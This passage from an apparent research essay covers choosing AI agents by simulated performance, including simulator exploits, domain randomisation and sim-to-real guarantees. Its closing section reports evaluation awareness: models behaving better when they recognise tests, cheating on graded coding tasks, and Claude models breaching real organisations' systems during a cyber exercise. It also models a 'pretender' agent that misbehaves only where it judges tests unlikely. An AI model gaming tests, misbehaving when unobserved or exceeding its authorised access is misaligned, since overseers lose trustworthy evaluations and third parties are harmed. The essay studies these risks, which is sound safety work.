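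The model had been accurate on the games it learned from, but on the agent's own games it predicted that 1.79 times as many towers would fall as actually did. To correct this, the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the agent's latest real games and penalised the agent for moving away from the policy that had done best in real games so far.

Robot training has the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) explains that errors accumulate in a long simulated sequence until the model shows the robot succeeding when it would have failed, and further training then optimises the robot's policy for that false success. It starts practice close to the decisive moments of a task, so that errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalises sequences that appear to be hallucinated. After 200 steps of training in a fixed model, its robot policy succeeded in 63.7% of tasks, up from 48.7%.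 These tests took place in a second simulator, so they don't show how the policy would do on a physical robot.

### Ranking robot policies without a robot

Comparing finished robot policies is a less demanding use of a simulator. Several groups now do this with neural networks that generate video of what the robot would see. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are still useful for ranking policies.

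The best correlations are very high. Jeon and Ye (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report 0.989 between generated and real performance, and 0.970 when they compare only rank order. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies evaluated on the same 90 sessions. *OSCAR* (2026) also found a significant correlation for seven policies over 65 sessions.

These tests differ in how much influence a policy has over its simulation. In *RoboWorld*, the policy receives each generated image and uses it to choose its next action, as a candidate would in Soto's simulator. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model receives the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, then generates the rest of the video. The policy never reacts to the generated video, so it cannot steer towards the model's errors.

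Where video models are wrong, they tend to be too generous. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks and found that both of the models it tried made the tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of this generosity to failed grasps that the video shows as successful. For the older models it tested, the best straight-line fit was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

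According to this line, a policy that always fails appears to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that always succeeds gets almost exactly the right score. The method in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, with a conventional simulator treated as the truth. Overrating the worst policies may matter little when choosing among four decent ones. It matters more in a search through every possible design, because nearly all the candidates are hopeless and one very large error is enough to rank one of them above the best.

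Simulated scores can rank policies in the wrong order even when only a few are compared. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies in five video models. When the models generated each image in only two steps to save computation, some ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Two models trained to make their internal representations predictable over time kept the right order.

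### What separates the successes from the failures

Most of the ranking studies compared three to seven policies, and nobody had trained those policies to score well in the video models. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that good agreement between simulated and real results on familiar policies may not extend to a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

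Even when simulated scores correlate highly with real outcomes across many candidates, the top-scoring candidate can fail in reality. Suppose that 1,000 policies have real success rates spread evenly between 0% and 60%, and that the simulator predicts each rate exactly. Suppose also that one more policy exploits an error in the simulator, so it scores 100% there but 0% in reality. The correlation is still about 0.98, as high as in the robot studies, because it is calculated over all 1,001 policies. But the search selects only the policy with the highest simulated score, which is the exploit.

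The strength of the search matters separately from the number of candidates. Training is also a search, because each update moves the agent towards whatever the simulator rewards. The clearest example is the battle game, where more training in the same model turned a winning agent into a losing one.

Optimising an agent harder also tends to take it further from the data the simulator was built from. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition. An agent that acts at random might meet that transition once in a hundred steps, while a trained agent can keep returning to it.

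They propose building simulators to withstand this. In the notation used here, and assuming that the outcome measure is correct, their objective is to choose the simulator with the smallest value of

max |R(d) − S(d)|,

where the maximum runs over all the candidates. This is the ε in the guarantee that the engineers lose at most 2ε. The method repeatedly looks for the policy that would expose the largest error and collects real data where that policy goes. In controlled tests, it reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

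Such data would be difficult to collect for selection by simulation. Engineers could collide two jets of gas in a laboratory and see that no carbon appears, but they couldn't test an industry that spans galaxies. They might also discover the simulation's worst error only when they built the candidate that exploits it.

Some of the failures in small systems would disappear with unlimited computing power. Sims's swimmers and the vibrating robots depended on time steps that were too long, and the reversed robot ranking came from generating images too quickly. Soto's engineers could make their time steps as short as they liked. More computing power wouldn't have corrected the carbon model, which was wrong about the forces between atoms extremely close together, or given Ha and Schmidhuber's network data on situations that nobody had recorded. Unmodelled physics would cause errors of this second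 type.

The small systems are evidence that an exploit doesn't need a large or intelligent design. At 32 bits per number, the 1,088 numbers in the Doom controller would take up about 35,000 bits, a minute fraction of the memory in Soto's box. The evolved creatures behaved even more simply, and the searches that found them covered only a tiny share of the possible designs. An exhaustive search in a simulator with comparable flaws would include all of these exploits and many more.

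These results provide much less evidence about whether a general agent could outscore the exploits, because no general agent was among the candidates. Soto expects his winner to notice that it has left the model and work out a new plan, which the Doom controller couldn't do. Dreamer 4 comes closer to a general agent because it coped with worlds it had never seen, but those worlds all followed the rules of the recorded game.

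Real tests also helped produce several of the successes. Ha and Schmidhuber compared temperature settings in the actual game, Kadian and colleagues used the robot's results to correct Habitat, and the battle-game agent needed regular real matches. In each case a failed test did little harm. The researchers could adjust the simulator and try again, but engineers who built a diamond maximiser might not get a second attempt.

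## Whether varying the simulated physics closes the gap

Domain randomisation is the standard remedy for errors in the physics among engineers who train robots in simulation. They run each candidate in many copies of the simulator with different masses, frictions and time delays, and choose the one that does best across the copies. Soto's perturbed simulators work on the same principle. The method removes many designs that work only if the simulated world is exactly as the programmers wrote it, but it is much less effective against errors that all the copies share.

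### Averaged and worst-case scores

Write ξ for the physical parameters of one copy, p(ξ) for the distribution from which the engineers draw them, and S(d, ξ) for the score of candidate d in that copy. The averaged score is

S̄(d) = E[S(d, ξ)] = ∫ S(d, ξ) p(ξ) dξ.

A more cautious search would use the worst-case score, which is the lowest that d gets in any permitted copy:

S_min(d) = min S(d, ξ).

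Suppose the original simulator has a friction coefficient of 0.5, and the copies have coefficients spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. In the invented figures below, the two delicate exploits work only if the coefficient is between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

| Candidate | Original simulator | Average over copies | Worst copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Fast design that fails on the most slippery 5% of surfaces | 90 | 85.5 | 0 |
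| Delicate exploit | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Delicate exploit with a larger payoff | 100,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Exploit that collides jets of gas | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaging multiplies an exploit's gain by the share of copies in which it works, here one in 400. This eliminates the first delicate exploit but not the second, which would still score highest. Worst-case scoring eliminates both, but it also rejects the fast design, which might be the better choice if very slippery surfaces are rare. Neither method affects the gas-jet exploit, because it doesn't depend on friction.

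Worst-case scoring also can't rank the candidates if one copy contains a hazard that no design can survive, because every candidate then has a worst score of zero. A compromise is to average over only the worst copies, say the worst 10%. The fast design would fail in half of those and score 45, so the general agent would beat it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method of this kind called EPOpt. It performed somewhat worse under ordinary conditions but better under harder ones, such as low friction.

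A delicate exploit can also survive as part of a larger design. A general agent could measure the friction first and use the 1,000-unit exploit only in the copies where it works. Its average would be about 82.3, higher than the plain general agent's. It would probably do little harm in reality, because it would rarely meet the conditions the exploit needs.

### Forces missing from every copy

Changing a parameter alters the size of a term in the equations, but it can't add a term that the programmers left out. Suppose the simulator slows a sliding machine by friction alone, at a constant rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the strength of gravity. In reality, air resistance also slows the machine, so its deceleration at speed v is

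μg + kv².

Let μ be 0.2, g be 9.8 metres per second squared, and k be 0.05 per metre. The machine then slows as if the coefficient of friction were about 0.205 at 1 metre per second and about 2.24 at 20 metres per second, so no single value is right at both speeds. An agent that measured the friction at low speed would expect the machine to slide about 100 metres from a starting speed of 20 metres per second, but it would stop after about 24.

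An agent that kept checking its speed might cope with this, since it would have met both strong and weak braking if the copies varied widely enough. A sideways magnetic force would be harder to prepare for. Friction only opposes motion, so changing the friction coefficient could not produce a sideways push, and nothing else in the copies would have given the agent practice with one.

The engineers could add random pushes to the simulation to stand in for unknown forces. Muratore and colleagues cite earlier work that trained simulated walkers under random disturbances, and other work in which one agent learns to hinder another. They warn that an unrestricted opponent can always create situations in which the other agent can't win, so that agent learns nothing. The engineers would therefore have to decide how strong the pushes can be and what form they can take. Pushes would also be a poor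 substitute for an effect such as nuclear fission, which changes what materials do.

The same limit applies to spurious effects. Split the error in copy i into a part c(d) that all copies share and a part uᵢ(d) that varies between copies and averages zero:

Sᵢ(d) = R(d) + c(d) + uᵢ(d).

Adding copies shrinks the average of the uᵢ towards zero but leaves c(d) unchanged. Suppose that R, c and each uᵢ are independent and follow standard normal distributions across the candidates. The candidate that scores best out of a million would then have an average real outcome of about 2.8 with one copy, 3.4 with unlimited copies and 4.9 with an exact simulator. If c has heavy tails instead, catastrophic Goodhart can still occur even with unlimited copies.

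What the engineers vary determines which errors the copies share. If the gas jets create carbon because of a rounding error, copies that round numbers differently might not show the effect. An exploit that scored 100 in half the copies and zero in the rest would average 50 and lose to the general agent. The rule that turns cold graphite into diamond is harder to remove because the programmers left temperature out of it, so it gives the same false result however the computer rounds numbers.

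The method is therefore reliable if reality is one of the simulated variations, or so close to one that the difference hardly matters. Otherwise, it is reliable only if reality resembles the variations in every respect the chosen agent depends on.

### Minimal simulations

Nick Jakobi based a method for evolving robot controllers on the second situation. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) starts from the observation that a simulator only has to be accurate about the things a controller uses, because errors in anything the controller ignores can't affect it.

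He divides the contents of a simulator into two groups. The "base set" consists of the interactions between robot and surroundings that the programmer has modelled, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The "implementation aspects" are whatever the programmer made up to complete the simulated world. Each controller goes through several trials, and the programmer changes the implementation aspects so much between trials that only a controller that ignores them can do well every time. The programmer also varies the base set slightly, so that the controller learns to tolerate small errors in it.

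The simulated physics has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues gave a simulated robot more noise than the real robot had, and kept the noise at the same level in every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise, so they did well in simulation but failed badly on the real robot, where there was less of it.

Jakobi's main example is a Khepera, a round robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive up a T-shaped maze, notice which side a light shone from along the way, and turn to that side at the junction. His simulation replaced the maze with two separate corridors. The simulated robot drove for a while along one endless corridor, then appeared in the middle of the other, facing the wall. The program was about 300 lines long and used two tables, one with 72 values and the other with 80.

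Near the junction, the simulated second corridor had a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. When that part of the wall was within range, the sensor readings were sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random, so a successful controller had to ignore that part of the wall. The corridors varied in width from 13 to 23 centimetres, and the first varied in length from 40 to 60 centimetres. Jakobi reports that controllers that did reliably well in this simulation were extremely robust in the real maze. He reports the same for a second robot, which had to use a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

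These results show that a very crude simulator can be good enough, as Soto believes. But they depended on Jakobi knowing which parts of his simulator were false. He says identifying these implementation aspects is the hardest part of the method, because most arise by accident. For example, a programmer may know only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13. If the simulated sensor always returns 7, controllers may come to depend on that value. Similarly, engineers who don't know that their simulator creates carbon from colliding jets have no reason to randomise that effect.

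The designers of a diamond maximiser could randomise whatever physics they have never tested. Jakobi suggests modelling only the places where a robot's interactions are simple and filling the rest with arbitrary, changing behaviour. If the designers treated matter at untested pressures this way, colliding jets might create carbon in one copy of the simulation, destroy it in another and explode in a third, so a design that always relied on such jets would do badly. This would protect the designers only from errors they already suspected, and the agent might have to give up methods that really work.

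Jakobi also warns that if he randomises too much, reliable controllers fail to evolve. An exhaustive search would still return its best candidate, but that candidate might be a cautious design that makes little diamond under any version of the physics.

### Simulation optimisation bias

In practice, engineers can run only a limited number of copies, and the search can overfit to the ones they happen to draw. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. If the engineers draw n copies, a candidate's score is

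Sₙ(d) = (1/n) Σ S(d, ξᵢ),

and the bias is

b = E[max Sₙ(d)] − max S̄(d),

where both maxima run over the candidates and E averages over the possible draws of n copies. The first term is the winning score that the engineers should expect to see. The second is the best score that any candidate could average over the whole distribution.

This is the optimizer's curse again, with the errors coming from the choice of copies. In every draw, the winner scores at least as high as the candidate with the highest S̄, so

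b ≥ 0.

Adding copies reduces the bias or leaves it unchanged. A score averaged over n + 1 copies equals the average of the n + 1 scores obtained by leaving out one copy at a time, and the maximum of an average can't exceed the average of the maxima.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person wants the lowest possible shot, doesn't know which planet they are on, and can change only how far the spring extends. With 30 random draws of the planet to learn from, the bias was about 0.91 metres.

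A small bias means the winning score is close to the best average over the simulators the engineers might have drawn. The bias does not measure errors that all those simulators share. If every simulator had the same false rule for making diamond, b would still fall to zero as n grew.

Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because it depends on the best possible candidate. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far their current candidate falls short of that one, and use the estimate to decide when to stop training. Their procedure is called SPOTA:

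1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of simulators.
2. Draw several new sets, and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in the simulators that trained the reference, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. Average these differences and calculate an upper confidence limit for the average.
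5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If training always found the best policy, the average difference would therefore tend to overstate the candidate's shortfall, which is the safer kind of error. In the catapult example, the candidate's shot was 4.23 metres higher than the best possible, while the estimate was 4.97 metres. But real training may find only a mediocre reference, and then the estimate can be too low. If a candidate beats a reference in some simulator, the procedure looks for a better reference and records a difference of zero if there is none.

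Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times on the first machine and 10 times on the second, with no further training. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's figures had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The policies trained on varied simulators, by SPOTA or EPOpt, succeeded in most cases.

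All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the ball machine. Muratore and colleagues believe the cause was something their model left out between the cart's gearwheel and its track, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear. The policies trained on varied physics usually coped with this. But the confidence limit would not have shown the problem, because the procedure assumes that the real machine is one of the simulated variations. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real system.

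### A guarantee if reality is among the variations

With that assumption, domain randomisation has a mathematical guarantee. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) considers a set of M simulators, one of which has exactly the dynamics of the real world. The engineers don't know which one, so they choose the policy with the highest average score over the set and run it in reality for H steps.

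Part of their proof is short enough to give here. Let Gᵢ(d) be the amount by which policy d falls short of the best possible policy in simulator i. Suppose there is some policy whose shortfall is at most C in every simulator. The shortfalls of that policy add up to at most MC. The policy with the highest average score has the smallest total shortfall, so its total is also at most MC. No shortfall is negative, so for the simulator that matches reality,

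G(w) ≤ MC.

The argument holds only if reality is in the set, because otherwise the real shortfall isn't part of the sum. A drawback of averaging is that the winning policy may have its whole shortfall in the one simulator that matches reality. If engineers instead chose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, the bound on the real shortfall would be C.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it applies even to a pretender. If one copy matched reality exactly, a pretender that stopped making diamond in reality would also stop in that copy, which would lower its average score. With a million copies, though, making nothing in that one would lower the average by only a millionth.

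To find a value for C, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that learns about its surroundings as it goes. They assume that in every simulator the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it acts suitably. The total shortfall in reality is then at most of the order of

D √[M³H log(MH)].

This grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. They also prove that, for large enough problems, every policy has some set of simulators in which its shortfall is at least on the order of √(DMH).

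The policy needs a memory because it has to infer from experience which simulator it is in. In 2018, for example, OpenAI gave a robot hand's controller a memory and trained it entirely in simulation to manipulate a cube, varying both the appearance of objects and physical properties such as friction. Chen and colleagues cite the resulting policy as one that worked on the real robot without further training.

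The guarantee would be weak for a large set of simulators. If the reward per step is at most 1, the shortfall over H steps can't exceed H, so the bound is informative only when it is below H. With 1,000 simulators and a D of 10, that requires about 3.6 trillion steps, ignoring the formula's unknown constant factor.

The assumption about D is also hard to meet in selection by simulation. An agent can easily move a robot arm back, but it can't return to its earlier state after destroying its own computer. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. Unfamiliar physics is especially dangerous in such cases because an agent may have to experiment to learn the laws, and it may be unable to undo a bad experiment.

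If friction can take any value in a range, the set of simulators is infinite and will almost never produce an exact copy of reality. Chen and colleagues then require a positive probability ν of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of reality. The policy's score must also change by no more than L times the distance between nearby simulators. By the same reasoning as before, the real shortfall is at most

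C/ν + Lε.

Here, a simulator is close to reality if the chosen policy would do almost equally well in both. If a force in the real world matters to the agent and no simulator includes it, there may be no simulators close to reality, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

Engineers can raise ν by using what they already know. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) attributes the steep growth of these bounds partly to drawing all simulators with equal probability and ignoring existing data from the real system. It instead studies fitting the distribution to that data before training begins. If that raised ν from 0.001 to 0.1, the first term of the bound would fall by a factor of 100. This method suits a one-shot choice because all the data can be collected before the search, but it can't help if the fitted simulators lack the right equations.

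### Simulators fitted to the policy

Other methods use real trials to find where a simulator is wrong. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) introduced one such method in evolutionary robotics, the transferability approach. According to Muratore and colleagues, it learns a function that scores each solution by how well the simulation matches reality. A search could then reject designs that perform well in the simulator but have low predicted transferability.

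This reduces the need to test every design, but the prediction is also an imperfect measure. If the engineers search exhaustively for the highest simulated score among designs predicted to transfer well, the search will include any exploit wrongly predicted to transfer well. The method is safer if the engineers can test each new winner in reality and correct the prediction when it is wrong.

More recently, *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) described a method that trains a policy in a simulator and then runs it in the real environment. The method calculates how a small change in the simulator's parameters would alter the trained policy, adjusts them in the direction that would improve the policy's real performance, and repeats the cycle.

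The method doesn't necessarily produce an accurate simulator. Anand and colleagues illustrated it with a small quadcopter that had to hover at a given point. The simulator started with half the true mass, so the trained policy hovered in the wrong place. The adjustments corrected the hovering, but the simulated mass settled at the wrong value. The "real" quadcopter was a second copy of the simulator, so this test didn't include any physics that the simulator couldn't express.

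The method of Dann and colleagues also depends on repeated contact with the real environment. They train an agent whose only reward is the simulator's error at each step, so it seeks out the situations that the simulator predicts worst. The data it collects there go into the next version of the simulator. In one example, a strong wind blows through the only gap in a wall. Data from random movement rarely covered the gap, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The error-seeking agent then collected more data around the gap, and the simulator learned to model the wind.

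Dann and colleagues trained new policies for four standard control tasks entirely inside the finished simulators. These policies came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while policies from a simulator trained in the usual way failed on three. Each method had first used a million steps of experience in the target environment, which was again a physics simulator, not a physical machine.

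The method improved accuracy in the most sensitive situations, but sometimes reduced it elsewhere. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, it cut the error in those situations from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

Their bound on the simulation gap is proportional to κ, the largest factor by which a policy may visit any situation more often than it appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 100. If the policy reaches a situation that never appears in the data, no finite κ is large enough.

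Engineers who can choose a diamond maximiser only once can't run each new winner in reality and then correct the simulator. Before the search, they could still run experiments designed to find the simulator's errors, and use the results to correct it or to vary its physics more widely. But these experiments can only test conditions that a laboratory can produce.

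## Whether current AI systems tell a test from the real world

Language-model agents are the closest current equivalent to candidates chosen for their behaviour in a simulation. Companies train and test them largely in artificial settings, with invented employers, staged temptations and automatically graded coding tasks, then release them to the public. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Tests mislead people about how a model behaves in real use only if it also behaves differently when it recognises them.

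### Asking models to spot a test

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

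At telling tests from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, and human reviewers scored 0.996. Ordinary chats were harder to classify, with scores of 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models and 0.81 for the humans. The models cited formatting, synthetic web pages and the style of the hidden "flags" used in security exercises, and the strongest ones named particular benchmarks. All the models answered "test" too often. The question itself sometimes revealed the test, because a real user would be unlikely to ask it.

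A model that can classify another model's transcript may not detect a test while taking it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) partly addresses this by collecting new test runs from each model, so that the model classifies its own behaviour. The dataset has 413 test runs and 333 real interactions.

Much of AI systems' apparent ability to tell a test from the real world comes from format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detection in chat transcripts largely failed when their format was transplanted, with a best AUROC of 0.622. Neutrally rewording questions from another dataset broke the classification in 13 of 36 models.

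Researchers can also look for the distinction inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 200 prompts from real chats and 200 from tests. The probes could separate the two in every model examined, whatever its size, including models that had only been through pre-training. They did better after the models had trained on example answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probes still found the distinction after rewording had ruined the models' answers. But test prompts and real prompts differ in subject and style, and a probe may detect those differences whether or not the model treats them as signs of a test.

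### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in some models this reasoning includes remarks that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that such remarks became more common as OpenAI's o3 model went through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to make it more capable. This stage came before any safety training.

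OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same run in more detail. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the rise was specific to alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that a broader habit they call metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden checks will run afterwards.

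Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the length of the reasoning barely changed. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training. There was no such increase when scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment instead.

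Models don't write down everything they recognise. In a task that tempted o3 to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the late stage of this training and the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

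Newer models mention tests more often. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says the rate is "significantly higher than in prior models". *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), published the same month, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its alignment results need to be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

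A model that remarks that it is being tested isn't necessarily scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic (eager to please) appeared to get better at detecting cues that they were being tested. A model that tries to work out what people want would have reason to notice when they are testing it.

### Whether the behaviour changes

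Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by steering, which means adding or suppressing a pattern in the model's activations. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn also described an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

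Steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to tests, so researchers compare it with random changes of the same kind. A later Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports such a comparison. Inhibiting one pattern that separated tests from conversations moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the random changes had much smaller effects. These experiments are the best evidence that some models behave better in tests because they recognise that they are being tested.

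The newest figures are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice.

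| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the choices changed. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell whether to think better or worse of the model's real conduct.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. It used a coding environment designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single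 environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model noticing one.

By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared did worse in a safety test than in comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether coding agents respected warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Engineers who relied on this test would have underrated every model's safety in real use.

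The cause seems to have been the purpose that the models inferred for the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

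Anthropic has produced a model that misbehaves because it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated freely on similar tasks, but on ungraded alignment tests it was no worse than the ordinary model. It helped with harmful requests only if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was visible, which is the opposite of how a model pretending to be aligned would behave.

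So a test can make current models look better or worse than they are. None of these experiments found a model that had long-term goals of its own and was waiting for release to pursue them.

### Taking the real world for a test

Models also sometimes write that they are being tested when they aren't. In Hsu and Arnesen's real cases, the models wrote that they were under evaluation 4.6% to 23.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% to 83.7% in the test. The real cases were chosen to resemble a safety test, which may explain why their rates are so high. In general samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

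Mistaking the real world for a test can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

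The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. Harmful software that it put online ran on 15 real systems.
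- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that the targets were simulated. It later concluded that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that an agent can have good evidence that its surroundings are real and still not act on it.

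Mythos 5 took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged the environment. Another of its reasons was that it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. Anthropic doesn't say why the date looked wrong. If it looked wrong because the model's training data came from earlier years, the model mistook a change in the world for a flaw in a simulation. An agent chosen in a simulator could make the same mistake when it met unfamiliar physics.

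When an agent doubts that its world is real, the effect on its behaviour depends on what it thinks the testers want. Such doubt might restrain an agent that is only pretending to be well behaved. In these exercises, the assigned task was to attack, so believing that nothing was real removed a reason to hold back.

### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests by their wording and set-up, testers can try to remove the clues. OpenAI has built tests from failures it observed in the real use of a long-running model, and its account of its safeguards for such models reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of failure that had already happened. Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic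 flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

Tests can make pretence harder without being perfectly realistic. Suppose a model rates how test-like each situation seems, and its ratings are normally distributed with the same spread in tests and in real use, but with a lower average in real use. A cautious pretender might misbehave only when its rating is so low that just one test in a million would be rated as low. If it distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.95, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on agent transcripts, it could still misbehave in about 0.8% of real situations. At 0.622, the best score after the format transplant, it could misbehave in only about eight in a million. The calculation doesn't hold if there is some conclusive sign of reality that testers can't fake,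 such as the factors of RSA-2048.

More capable models also notice clues that earlier ones missed, so a setting that looked realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness as a limit on its tests. According to Infobae's summary, newer models more easily notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Even a simulation built from real conversations can look artificial if its simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

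These clues all come from how people write and assemble tests, not from errors in simulated physics, so they only indirectly support the argument that a superintelligent candidate would recognise any simulation. The trend across model generations favours the argument, since better models can recognise a test from subtler clues. Testers can respond by comparing a simulated tool with the real one and correcting the differences, which engineers can't do for unknown physics.
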